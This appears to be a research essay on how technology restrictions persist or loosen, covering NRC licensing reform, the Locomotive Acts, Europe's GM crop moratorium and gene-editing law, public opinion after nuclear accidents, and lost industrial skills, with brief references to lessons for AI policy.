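The future of the ALARA standard is unclear. POWER says the order told the NRC to replace it, while the law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) says the order only asked the agency to reconsider it. The final version of Part 53 leaves the term out and refers to the NRC's general radiation standards. Those standards have long contained an ALARA requirement, so deleting the term from Part 53 may not change what operators have to do.

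### Whether activity came back

In the year after the order, the NRC issued its first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, to TerraPower in Wyoming. It also approved the restart of the closed Palisades plant in Michigan and renewed 18 operating licences. The renewals are valuable because they keep existing reactors running, but they don't revive construction. TerraPower had applied for its permit in March 2024, before the order and the ADVANCE Act, so the reforms can't explain why it wanted to build.

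New customers may matter as much as new rules. In August 2026 the US Army awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and run very small reactors at its bases, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. The US government aims to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. When reporters asked whether the country was on track, Nieh declined to give a forecast, saying only that the licensing rules would be ready when companies were. The companies will also need construction skills that the industry has largely lost.

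Both reversals depended on a president who took responsibility for them and on companies with money at stake. A regulator can point to the president's order if something goes wrong, so it may expect less blame. New evidence also directly addressed the original complaint about supersonic flight, whereas the dispute over small radiation doses has changed little.

The nuclear reforms could go too far (last row of the regulator table). The NRC is losing staff unusually fast, and the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the most senior people were leaving and that interns and fellows would replace them. If inexperienced reviewers working to tight deadlines miss something and an accident follows,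 rules will probably start to accumulate again and be stricter than before.

Without an accident, the new, looser rules could last a long time. A later president can withdraw an executive order in a day, but changing a final regulation usually means another round of proposals, public comments and possibly lawsuits. The same slow process helped keep the old rules in place.

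## Organised opponents and scattered beneficiaries

The supersonic ban and the nuclear licensing rules began to loosen after companies with money at stake pressed for change. Many other restrictions last because nobody pushes to lift them. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake will usually organise better than a large group whose members each have a little. This can be true even if the large group has more to lose in total.

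Suppose a rule costs ten million consumers $5 each and saves a thousand producers $50,000 each, so that both totals are $50 million. Suppose also that either side could spend $1 million on a campaign that shifts the chance of repeal by 20 percentage points in its favour, and that asking members for money costs $2 per member.

| | Consumers | Producers |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 10 million | 1,000 |
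| Stake per member | $5 | $50,000 |
| Value of the campaign to the whole group | $10 million | $10 million |
| Value to each member | $1 | $10,000 |
| Each member's share of the $1 million | 10 cents | $1,000 |
| Cost of asking everyone | $20 million | $2,000 |

The campaign would cost either side $1 million and be worth $10 million to it. But asking the consumers to contribute would cost another $20 million, more than the campaign is worth to them, so they do nothing.

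A producer that contributes nothing still benefits just as much from a successful campaign as one that pays. Olson thought groups overcome this problem by offering something that only paying members receive, such as technical advice or cheap insurance. A campaign can also go ahead if one member is big enough to fund it alone. A producer with a fifth of the industry's savings would gain $2 million from the campaign, so it could pay the whole $1 million and still be $1 million better off.

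The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies into four types by whether their benefits fall on a few people or many, and whether their costs do. The four types apply to restrictions as follows.

| | A few people bear the cost | Many people share the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A few people benefit | Interest-group politics: Britain's ban on exporting machinery, which textile manufacturers defended and machine makers fought | Client politics: the $5 rule above |
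| Many people benefit | Entrepreneurial politics: the whaling moratorium | Majoritarian politics: the supersonic ban, before any firm had a quiet aircraft to sell |

Client politics should produce the most durable restrictions, since the people they burden barely notice. In entrepreneurial politics, a campaigner or politician has to rally many people against a few who will fight back, so restrictions are hard to pass. A restriction can also change category when an industry forms around the technology.

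### The Locomotive Acts

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament dropped the national requirement for a flag in 1878, but kept the walker and the speed limits. People had good reason to object to the vehicles, most of which were heavy steam engines that damaged roads and frightened horses. Railways and coach operators also did not want a new competitor, while the people who would later want a fast road vehicle had never seen one.

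Cars from France and Germany changed this. Only a handful had reached Britain by 1895, but their owners were rich, and the men who hoped to manufacture them expected to get rich. Sir David Salomons, an engineer who owned a car, held a motor exhibition in Tunbridge Wells that October and founded the Self-Propelled Traffic Association in December. Harry Lawson, a company promoter who was buying up motor patents, launched the British Daimler company a month later. In August 1896 Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons from the old rules and let them travel at up to 14 miles an hour, a limit officials then cut to 12.

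The timing fits Olson's argument, but lobbying wasn't the only cause. The previous government had introduced a similar bill in 1895, before Salomons founded his association, and the bill lapsed when that government fell. Cars were also much lighter than steam engines, which weakened the complaint about road damage. Parliament lifted the restrictions only for the vehicles that had new and energetic supporters, and kept heavy engines tightly restricted.

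### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

Seed firms lost to European consumers over genetically modified crops. Olson's argument, applied simply, would have predicted the opposite, because shoppers were numerous and each had little at stake. Harrison's *Go Mobilize? Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI*, a history of the campaign, reports that worldwide sales of GM seed rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. Three firms held about half the market, and one of them, Monsanto, spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign.

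*Technological revolution meets policy and the market* (Bernauer and Meins, 2003) attributes Europe's stricter regulation of genetically modified crops partly to public outrage, which made it easier for campaign groups to organise. Groups such as Greenpeace had members and staff, so they had already done most of the organising needed to lobby. European seed firms, food companies and farmers also wanted different things, and campaigners could press national governments as well as the EU. In the United States, these producers stayed united and dealt with one central government.

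Seed firms wanted quick approvals. When individual countries began banning crops that the EU had approved, the firms came to support uniform European rules, even strict ones. Campaigners wanted approvals halted, food labelled and, in many cases, GM crops kept out of European fields. Supermarkets mainly wanted to keep their customers. GM ingredients saved them little, and shoppers who disliked them could go to a rival, so the major chains removed the ingredients between March 1998 and the spring of 1999.

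Farmers were divided, and some joined the campaign against GM crops. A European Commission review in 2000 found that the crops saved labour and pesticide, but that the seed cost more and yields tended to be lower. Farm subsidies also protected European growers from cheaper foreign competition. Farmers had much less reason than the seed firms to fight for a crop that supermarkets might refuse to buy.

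Approvals of GM products stopped before any government announced a halt; the last came in April 1998, according to BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999). In June 1999, EU environment ministers rejected a formal moratorium because Britain objected that it would be illegal, The Independent reported. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals anyway until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products. In their statement, reproduced in the Danish parliament's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), they cited a need "to restore public and market confidence". At least six other governments also called for stricter rules, according to edie's *EU environment ministers freeze GMO authorisations*.

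Five countries could block approvals because of how the EU counted votes. Ministers needed 62 of 87 votes to approve a product, so 26 votes could block it, and the five countries had 30. If ministers deadlocked, the European Commission could decide instead. It held back for five years while the EU wrote the new rules, which took effect in April 2004. Ministers then deadlocked over a GM sweetcorn, and on 19 May the Commission approved it, as Agence Europe's *Commission authorises import and sales of Bt 11 genetically modified sweetcorn* (2004) recounts. The opponents still had enough votes to block approval by ministers, but the Commission was no longer willing to hold back.

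That approval covered importing and eating the sweetcorn but not growing it. Since 1998 the EU has approved only one new GM crop for cultivation, a potato grown for industrial starch, in 2010. Its maker, BASF, stopped selling it in Europe two years later and moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States. In 2013 Monsanto said it would withdraw most of its applications to grow new crops in Europe. A long restriction can therefore reduce the opposition to it, because the firms with most to gain from repeal give up and leave.

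### Narrow interests or widely held views

It may be unfair to treat the restriction's supporters as just another organised interest. From 1996 to 1999, opposition to GM technology rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain, according to Harrison's history. Most European consumers were still unhappy about GM food when the Commission approved the sweetcorn, DW reported. Few of them stood to profit from the restriction. On this view, the governments that blocked approvals were representing their voters, and the seed industry was the narrow interest.

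This reply is largely right about Europe. Opposition was already high in many countries, especially the five that led the blocking, before the campaign took off, so campaigners didn't invent it. Hostile press coverage probably increased it, as did mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which had anything to do with the safety of GM food. People can sincerely hold a view without good evidence for it. Opposing GM food was also easy, because livestock farmers could still import GM feed. Times Higher Education's *Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions* (2004) notes that Europe had allowed imports of the same maize as grain since 1998 and used it widely in feed. Meat from animals that ate it needed no GM label, so many shoppers may not have known about the feed.

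A restriction supported only by a narrow interest is likely to weaken once the people who would gain from repeal get organised, but one that most voters support can survive that opposition, as a trade dispute over GM crops shows.

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina, all big exporters of GM crops, challenged the EU's restrictions on those crops at the World Trade Organization. Its panel ruled in September 2006 that the EU had applied a de facto moratorium and had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 products in dispute. It also found that the national bans were not based on proper risk assessments. The panel rejected several other claims and did not rule on whether the crops were safe. In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate, but a month later both sides had the arbitration suspended. *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, by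 the Office of the United States Trade Representative, which brought the American case, still lists the dispute as pending.

The exporters had money, lawyers and a favourable ruling, but the cultivation of genetically modified crops in Europe hardly changed. In 2015 the EU gave its members a firmer legal basis for national bans by letting them restrict cultivation for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without claiming a risk to health or the environment. Nine countries had bans before the change. Nineteen soon used the new opt-out for all or part of their territory, and the seed companies did not contest this.

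The EU now grows one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998. Almost all of it is grown in Spain, and the rest in Portugal. Harrison puts the area under GM crops in Europe at less than 100,000 hectares a year by 2018, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. Spanish plantings have shrunk since then.

### The 2026 law on gene-edited crops

Gene editing can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that gene-edited plants still fell under the GM rules. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament voted by 431 to 201, with 29 abstentions, to exempt some of these plants. *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants* (Brunton, 2026) reports that the law took effect on 16 July, but that most of it will apply only after two years.

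The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced (NGT-1) are exempt from the GM rules, though their seed must be labelled. Plants with more extensive changes (NGT-2) still need a risk assessment and approval, and countries can ban their cultivation. Organic farmers may not use either category.

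The politics had changed since the 1990s. Seed companies, food manufacturers and the main European farmers' organisation, Copa-Cogeca, all backed the law, as Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026) reports. Their coalition had broken up over GM crops, but this time it held together. Organic farming groups opposed the law. One of their main objections, which safety data could not resolve, was that patents would give large companies control over seeds.

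The law creates an exception to the GM restriction but does not end it. Crops containing genes from other species stay under the old rules, and so does any gene-edited plant that tolerates herbicides or makes its own insecticide. Most of the world's GM crops have at least one of these traits, including the maize that Spain grows. An exception can still become more important than the rule, as happened in Britain, where an 1896 exemption for light vehicles soon covered most of the motor traffic on the roads. If breeders can get drought tolerance and disease resistance from small edits, they may have little reason to fight for anything else, and the restriction on older GM crops could last longer.

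### Evidence on what protest achieves

Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, looked for cases where protest had slowed a technology, to judge whether protest could slow AI. Harrison estimated how much protest, including public campaigning, had raised the probability of each outcome.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stricter British climate policy, 2019 | 40–70 |
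| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard solar geoengineering test | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to GM approvals | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British geoengineering test | 10–30 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear treaties after Reagan's move | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
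| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international limits on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

If Europe had a 40 percent chance of halting GM approvals without protest, the estimate implies a 70 to 90 percent chance with protest. Nobody can observe either probability, and the halt doesn't mean protest had made that outcome certain.

The two geoengineering tests show how much judgement goes into these figures. Harvard's advisory committee put SCoPEx on hold about a month after Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, published a letter against it. Because of that timing, Harrison thinks the campaign was probably the main reason. More than fifty groups eventually signed a letter criticising SPICE, but its organisers had already postponed the test when the letter appeared, and its lead scientist blamed a conflict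 of interest over a patent application.

Harrison spent only two to four hours on most of the cases. The GM history took 70 to 80 hours and drew on a survey of six historians, so that estimate deserves more trust. Because all the cases on the list ended in some form of restraint, they can't show how often protest fails. The low figures for treaties are still informative because Harrison is sympathetic to protest and had taken part in AI protests himself. They suggest that campaigners have more influence over one university or government than over an agreement between many.

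These estimates concern whether protest helped bring about a restriction, which can outlast the protest. Harrison found no GM protest in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Small groups got the supermarkets and a few governments to act, and national opt-outs now keep most of Europe's fields free of GM crops without the need for further protest.

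## How long public alarm lasts after a disaster

A few campaigners can defend a restriction for decades, but the wider public usually loses interest much sooner. The economist Anthony Downs described how this happens in *Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972). He thought that many of America's domestic problems go through an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. The problem exists, and may be at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are worried.
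2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that the government can solve the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realise that a solution would cost a lot and require sacrifices from many of them.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, anxious or bored, and another problem takes over the news.
5. The problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but agencies and programmes created while interest was high usually survive.

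Downs expected this cycle when a problem hurts only a minority, comes from something that benefits a majority or a powerful few, and is no longer exciting to watch. Nuclear accidents fit this description fairly well. Few people live near the damaged plant, millions use nuclear electricity, and the dramatic pictures stop when the emergency ends.

### Evidence for the cycle

The rise and fall in news coverage is the easiest part of the cycle to check. Salon (2010) compared New York Times stories about Hurricane Katrina, the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and the Haiti earthquake, and found this pattern each time. Two of the disasters happened abroad, so the cycle isn't limited to domestic problems. The political scientist Danny Hayes, quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012), says that journalists move on unless new events draw them back.

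Downs based his cycle on his own impressions, so *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an agency or office. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it, which supports Downs's claim that government stays more active after the public loses interest. But housing, which Peters and Hogwood left out of that comparison, peaked in the 1940s and was no more active after the peak than before it.

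In a comparison with Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, government activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of twelve areas and in the following decade in four. Because the data are grouped by decade, they can't show whether officials acted within months or years of a disaster.

Attention doesn't always lead to new laws. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups often try to widen or shut down that debate. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil along the Alaskan coast, and Congress passed a law on oil spills the next year. Birkland (1997) argues in *After Disaster* that outrage at the visible damage ended fourteen years of deadlock. The accident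 at Three Mile Island produced less concrete results because its effects were harder to see and nuclear politics was already polarised. This applies more to Congress than to the nuclear regulator, which could add rules without a vote in Congress.

### The time available to pass a law

Suppose a disaster raises the share of people who want action by *a* percentage points, and this increase halves every *h* months. If a bill needs an increase of at least *m* points to pass, supporters have

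*h* × log₂(*a*/*m*)

months to pass it. With *a* at 40, *m* at 10 and *h* at six months, they have a year. A disaster that raised support by 80 points would give them only six months more. Having a bill ready can therefore matter more than the size of the shock. The oil spill law took about seventeen months, but Congress had been arguing over versions of it for years. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* makes a related recommendation, that people who want to influence the response to an AI accident should start shaping media coverage before it happens.

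The formula assumes that alarm fades smoothly. A second accident can restart it, and changes in the price of energy can hide it.

### American opinion on nuclear power

The longest series of polls covers both the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, in Japan. Since 1983 the polling firm Bisconti Research has asked Americans whether they strongly or somewhat favour or oppose "the use of nuclear energy as one of the ways to provide electricity". Bisconti Research (2026) reports that support rose from about half in 1983 to a record of about three-quarters in May 2026. Neither accident prevented that rise, but the first and last polls alone don't show how far support fell in between.

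When Gallup first asked a similar question in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, 57 percent were in favour and 37 percent were opposed. The table combines this question with two others from Gallup (2026), one about building a plant "in your area" and one about whether the country should put more, less or the same emphasis on nuclear power. The remaining figures come from Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* and The Washington Times (2023).

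| Year | Favour nuclear energy | Favour a plant in their area | Want more emphasis on nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 57% | – | – |
| 2001 | Evenly divided | 34% | – |
| 2007 | – | 40% | – |
| 2010 | 62% | – | – |
| 2012 | 57% | – | – |
| 2013 | – | – | 37% |
| 2016 | Majority opposed | – | – |
| 2019 | Evenly divided | – | 32% |
| 2021 | – | – | 39% |
| 2022 | 51% | – | – |
| 2023 | 55% | – | – |
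| 2025 | 61% | – | – |
| 2026 | – | 45% | 46% |

Support for nuclear power fell by five points between 2010 and 2012, but the fall came before Fukushima. Gallup had already found support at 57 percent, the same level as in 2012, in a poll that ended days before the accident. Any drop caused by Fukushima had disappeared within a year.

Americans' support for nuclear power in Gallup's polls reached its low point in 2016, five years after the Fukushima accident, which is late for a reaction to it. Gallup points out that energy was relatively cheap that year, and that Americans have generally liked nuclear power more when oil prices were high. The return to 61 percent by 2025 is therefore probably not a slow recovery from Fukushima.

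The exact level of support is uncertain. The *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2025) found 72 percent in favour, compared with 61 percent in Gallup's poll that year. All of Bisconti's respondents took a side, while 4 percent of Gallup's did not, but excluding those people raises Gallup's figure only to 64 percent, so most of the gap has another cause. Bisconti has also polled for a nuclear industry group. The trend within either series is more reliable than a comparison between them.

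More people support nuclear power in general than want a plant nearby. In March 2026, 53 percent of respondents opposed one in their area. Support for a local plant was five points higher than in 2007, but each poll has a margin of error of about four points, so the increase may only reflect sampling error.

### Germany and Japan after Fukushima

Since alarm tends to fade, it should have the most lasting effect when politicians quickly pass laws in response. Germany's phase-out of nuclear power after the Fukushima accident seems to support this. Within four days of the accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced that the country's seven oldest reactors would close for three months. Her government decided on a full phase-out before the three months were up. On 30 June 2011, less than four months after the accident, parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close eight reactors permanently and the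 other nine in stages by the end of 2022.

The German law stayed in force after the alarm had faded. During the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the government let the last three reactors run past their deadline, but only until 15 April 2023. They closed that day, although in a poll that month for the broadcaster ARD, 59 percent of Germans thought the phase-out was wrong and 34 percent thought it was right.

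Japan suffered the accident itself but did not legislate a phase-out. It had 54 reactors before the disaster, and by May 2012 all of them were offline. In September 2012 the government announced a goal of ending nuclear power in the 2030s, but the opposition won an election that December and dropped the goal.

A new safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, began work in the same month as that announcement, under a law that parliament had passed in June. It issued stricter standards in 2013, and reactors still have to meet them before restarting. The same public alarm led to both the goal and the regulator, but only the regulator, which had a legal basis, survived. This is better evidence for the rule than the contrast between Germany and Japan, because it compares two policies in one country. It isn't conclusive, since ending nuclear power would have cost Japan far more than inspecting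 reactors carefully.

Japan's first reactor restarted under the new standards in August 2015, and ten had restarted by the end of 2021, while most of the public still opposed restarts. In the Asahi newspaper's polls, supporters of restarts first outnumbered opponents in February 2023, by 51 to 42 percent, almost twelve years after the Fukushima accident. Alarm lasted much longer in Japan than in the United States, but plants that had met the legal conditions and won local approval still restarted.

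Japan restarted a fifteenth reactor in January 2026, according to *Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026), from the website Nippon.com. The reactor, at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, had been offline for nearly fourteen years and is the first to restart under Tokyo Electric Power, the company that ran Fukushima. Power Technology's *Japan’s nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData* (2026) puts Japan's nuclear output at 101 terawatt-hours in 2025, a little over a third of its 2010 level.

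By early 2023, opinion in both Germany and Japan had turned in favour of keeping or restarting reactors. Germany still closed its last three under a law that set closing dates, while Japan kept restarting its own under a law that set conditions for reopening. The laws can't explain all of the difference, because Germany also had a strong anti-nuclear movement and a Green party that had already served in government, and Japan imports nearly all its fuel.

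Distrust can also return. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric Power had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant. The regulator announced in July that the company had tried to cover up evidence, and in September the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors there. Nippon.com says the scandal has revived public anxiety about nuclear power. Plants that have restarted also face a storage problem unrelated to alarm. Yamaguchi (2026) reports in *Reactor reboot at world’s largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* that the pools for used fuel at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and two others will be full in five years.

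### When the rule fails

Laws passed in response to public alarm don't always last. Germany passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, but Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, months before Fukushima. After Three Mile Island, Sweden held a referendum and its parliament decided to close every reactor by 2010. In 2010, parliament voted instead to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. A law lasts only as long as its supporters can block repeal, and a distant closing date gives its opponents time to win an election.

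A second disaster can keep a weakening restriction in place. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and the country closed its plants. By 2009 the government had passed a law to bring nuclear power back. Italy held another referendum in June 2011, three months after Fukushima, and about 94 percent of voters rejected the government's plans. Without the second accident, the restriction might have ended after about twenty years.

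People also keep using some disasters as arguments long after most of the public has stopped worrying about them. The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, mostly outside the United States. In 1962, Congress required drug makers to prove that their products were effective as well as safe. More than sixty years later, few Americans fear thalidomide itself, but opponents of faster drug approvals still cite it as a simple argument against loosening the rules.

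### Signs to watch

| Sign | When it suggests a lasting slowdown | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| News coverage | New accidents or political disputes keep producing stories | Coverage may fall because a law has settled the matter |
| Opinion polls | Answers to the same question stay well below their earlier level after a year | Prices or party politics may have moved opinion |
| Bills | One passes within about a year and has no expiry date | It may only order a study, or set a deadline that a later government can move |
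| Agencies | A new one has its own staff and budget, and the power to refuse permission | It may also give the activity a way to resume |
| Campaign groups | They had members and money before the disaster | They may keep citing it without being able to block repeal |

Coverage in the first month shows how alarmed people are, but is little help in predicting what will remain a year later. By then it is more useful to check whether the bills that have passed set a closing date, a condition for resuming, or neither. Once a restriction is several years old, the agency's decisions are a better guide than opinion polls, as Japan's first ten reactor restarts showed.

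## Lost skills and suppliers, and what revives a stalled technology

A technology may not come back even after the public has calmed down and regulators are willing to approve it, because the people and companies that built it have left the field. When orders fall, some suppliers close or turn to other work, and experienced workers retire without training replacements. The next unit then costs more, which puts off more customers. By this stage the stall keeps itself going, and removing its original cause may do little to end it.

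How bad this gets depends on how strongly orders react to costs and costs react to orders. Suppose a 1 percent rise in cost cuts orders by *e* percent, and a 1 percent fall in orders raises cost by *f* percent. If some outside event raises costs by *x* percent, the drop in orders adds another *e* × *f* × *x* percent, and so on. As long as *e* × *f* is below 1, the total rise is

*x* / (1 − *e* × *f*)

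If *e* is 2 and *f* is 0.3, a 10 percent shock eventually raises costs by 25 percent, and costs can fall back once the shock is over. If *e* is 4, *e* × *f* is 1.2, so each round is bigger than the last and orders shrink until hardly any are left. Reversing the original 10 percent shock won't then bring the suppliers back.

By industry estimates, the number of companies certified to supply reactor parts to the American nuclear industry fell from about 400 in 1980 to about 80 by 2008.

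A large, established technology normally has what the historian Thomas Hughes called momentum. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, describe how its suppliers, engineering schools, regulators and working habits help keep it on the same path. A stalled technology gradually loses this support and has to compete with rivals that still have it.

### Learning and forgetting

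Learning by doing is often summarised in a formula called the learning curve. Each time the total number of units ever built doubles, the cost of the next one falls by a fixed share, *L*. If the first unit costs *C*₁, unit number *n* costs

*C*ₙ = *C*₁ × (1 − *L*)^(log₂ *n*)

With *L* at 20 percent, the second unit costs 80 percent as much as the first, the fourth 64 percent and the eighth 51 percent. If an industry stops after ten units instead of building eighty, it misses three doublings, so its cost per unit is 1/0.8³, or about 1.95, times what it would have been.

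That example suits solar panels better than reactors, since planners expect a smaller *L* for nuclear power and American costs rose with experience.

| Cost fall per doubling | Cost after missing three doublings, relative to carrying on |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.17 times |
| 10% | 1.37 times |
| 20% | 1.95 times |
| 30% | 2.92 times |

The formula also assumes that experience lasts forever. The economist Lanier Benkard tested this in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), using Lockheed's labour records for each L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Labour hours per aircraft fell steeply at first, but rose again after Lockheed cut production in the mid-1970s. Benkard estimated that the company lost about 39 percent of its accumulated experience each year and had to replace it by building more aircraft.

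At that rate, a factory loses 0.71 doublings of experience for each year it sits idle, since log₂(1/0.61) is 0.71. If *L* is 20 percent, the cost of its next unit rises by about 17 percent a year. The factory would lose three doublings in a little over four years, in addition to any learning it missed by not building.

Other estimates vary widely. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, found that American shipyards in the Second World War lost about a quarter of their experience every month. The economist Peter Thompson later used better records for the same ships and found a rate several times lower. Aircraft factories and wartime shipyards also had high worker turnover, so their rates may not apply to every industry. A written reactor design lasts longer than a welder's skill, but building the reactor requires both.

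### Building reactors after a long gap

In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the first reactors it had approved for construction since 1978. The owners expected to spend about $14 billion and the reactors to start running in 2016 and 2017. The reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, about seven years late, and cost around $35 billion including financing.

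Construction at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia began before engineers had finished the detailed design. Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, had hoped to save money by having large sections made in a factory, but the factory, in Louisiana, had little experience of nuclear work and delivered many of them late or with defects. The reactor vessels came from South Korea. Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017, largely because of its losses at Vogtle and at a similar project in South Carolina. The South Carolina owners gave up that July after spending about $9 billion. Vogtle's owners carried on, but struggled with high staff turnover and faulty electrical work. Independent monitors for Georgia's utility regulator criticised the owners' unrealistic schedules.

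The new reactor design probably explains much of the delay at Vogtle, where each reactor took about ten years. China had plenty of experienced builders when it started four reactors of the same design in 2009 and 2010, yet those took nearly nine years each, partly because of trouble with American-made coolant pumps. Lost skills may explain more of the cost than of the delay, because work that is slow or has to be redone is expensive when thousands of people are on the payroll.

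US Energy Department officials have estimated that Vogtle's second reactor cost at least 20 percent less than the first. A third might have cost even less, but nobody ordered one in time to keep the workforce together.

South Korea avoided such a long gap. From the late 1980s it built about a dozen reactors to much the same design, with the same utility and main supplier, and usually finished each in five or six years. Costs fell, according to the utility's unaudited figures. Between 2012 and 2024, Korean firms built four reactors of a newer design at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates. Estimates of the total cost range from $24 billion to $32 billion.

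| | Vogtle 3 and 4 | Barakah |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 2.2 gigawatts | 5.6 gigawatts |
| Time to build each reactor | About 10 years | About 8 years |
| Approximate total cost | $35 billion | $24–32 billion |
| Cost per kilowatt | $16,000 | $4,300–5,700 |

Continuous building explains only part of this difference, because Barakah also had cheaper labour and state finance. The project still ran about three years late. In 2017 a new South Korean government cancelled plans for more reactors at home, but work continued on several already under way. Suppliers therefore still had orders when the next government reversed the policy.

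France shows that a country can lose skills while running dozens of reactors. It began building Flamanville 3 in 2007, sixteen years after its previous construction start. An official review in 2019 blamed the project's problems on a widespread loss of skills, unrealistic estimates and poor management. Infodujour's *Nucléaire* (2026) reports that the reactor reached full power in December 2025, eighteen years after construction began. The estimated cost of France's next six reactors has risen by 41 percent since 2021, so any lessons from Flamanville have not yet lowered the estimates.

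### Why cloud seeding came back

Skills can survive a collapse in funding if a few people keep using them. Zahar Koretsky, who studies how people abandon technologies, thinks a technology depends on materials, competence and a shared idea of what it is for. In *Pulling the plug on a technology* (Maastricht University, 2019), he calls these "the means, the skills and the 'wills'".

One of his cases is cloud seeding, in which aircraft release substances such as silver iodide to change how much rain or snow falls. By 1974 the United States was spending about $100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, on research into it. After the press revealed that the military had used it in Vietnam, people argued over whether it was a weapon or a tool for farmers. The government cut funding, and by 2000 it was spending barely $1 million a year.

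States and private companies kept seeding clouds on a small scale to supply water and help with forest fires, and some of the expertise passed into meteorology. In the 1990s, interest in geoengineering as a response to global warming gave cloud seeding a new purpose. By 2010, the area seeded in the United States was at least twice as large as in its earlier peak years, according to Koretsky's chapter in *Technologies in Decline*. Koretsky and van Lente call this an incomplete phase-out in *Technology phase-out as unravelling of socio-technical configurations* (2020). Research and use followed different paths, so someone looking only at the federal budget would have wrongly concluded that cloud seeding had ended.

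Koretsky contrasts this with the Ural, a popular Soviet computer of the 1960s. Its chief designer left and junior engineers followed him, while the ministry moved resources to a rival series. The remaining team was short of good parts and had to use punch cards instead of magnetic disks. Customers switched to the rival, and the Ural had almost disappeared by the 1980s.

Koretsky argues that cloud seeding returned because its materials, skills and purpose were all still available, whereas those of the Ural computer were not. But he acknowledges that the Ural also had a direct substitute, while cloud seeding did not. This left little reason to revive the obsolete computer, whatever skills remained.

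His example of nuclear power in Eastern Europe after the Soviet collapse is more convincing, because people still needed the electricity. Many specialists left for more stable countries, and one station no longer had enough skilled staff to run all its reactors. Each country had specialised in certain parts, so spares were hard to get. Equipment failures interrupted service more often.

Koretsky also distinguishes weak decline, in which people stop using a technology but could easily start again, from strong decline, in which the equipment, skills and purpose are no longer linked. He classifies nuclear weapons testing as weak decline. That is a reason not to assume the long pause in testing is permanent, because the governments that stopped have deliberately kept much of the expertise.

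### Do technologies catch up after a pause?

A stalled technology could also progress unusually fast once work resumes, because other industries kept improving the things it needs during the pause. This is known as overhang. For example, a racing-car designer who returns after ten years can use the better engines developed in the meantime.

Suppose a pause lasts *T* years and a share *a* of the field's normal progress comes from some input. During the pause, the input improves at a fraction *k* of its usual pace. The field can then quickly recover

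*a* × *k* × *T*

years of progress. If *a* is 60 percent and the input improves as fast as ever, a five-year pause leaves three years of progress ready to use. But if the paused field was the input's main customer, *k* might fall to one-half, leaving only a year and a half.

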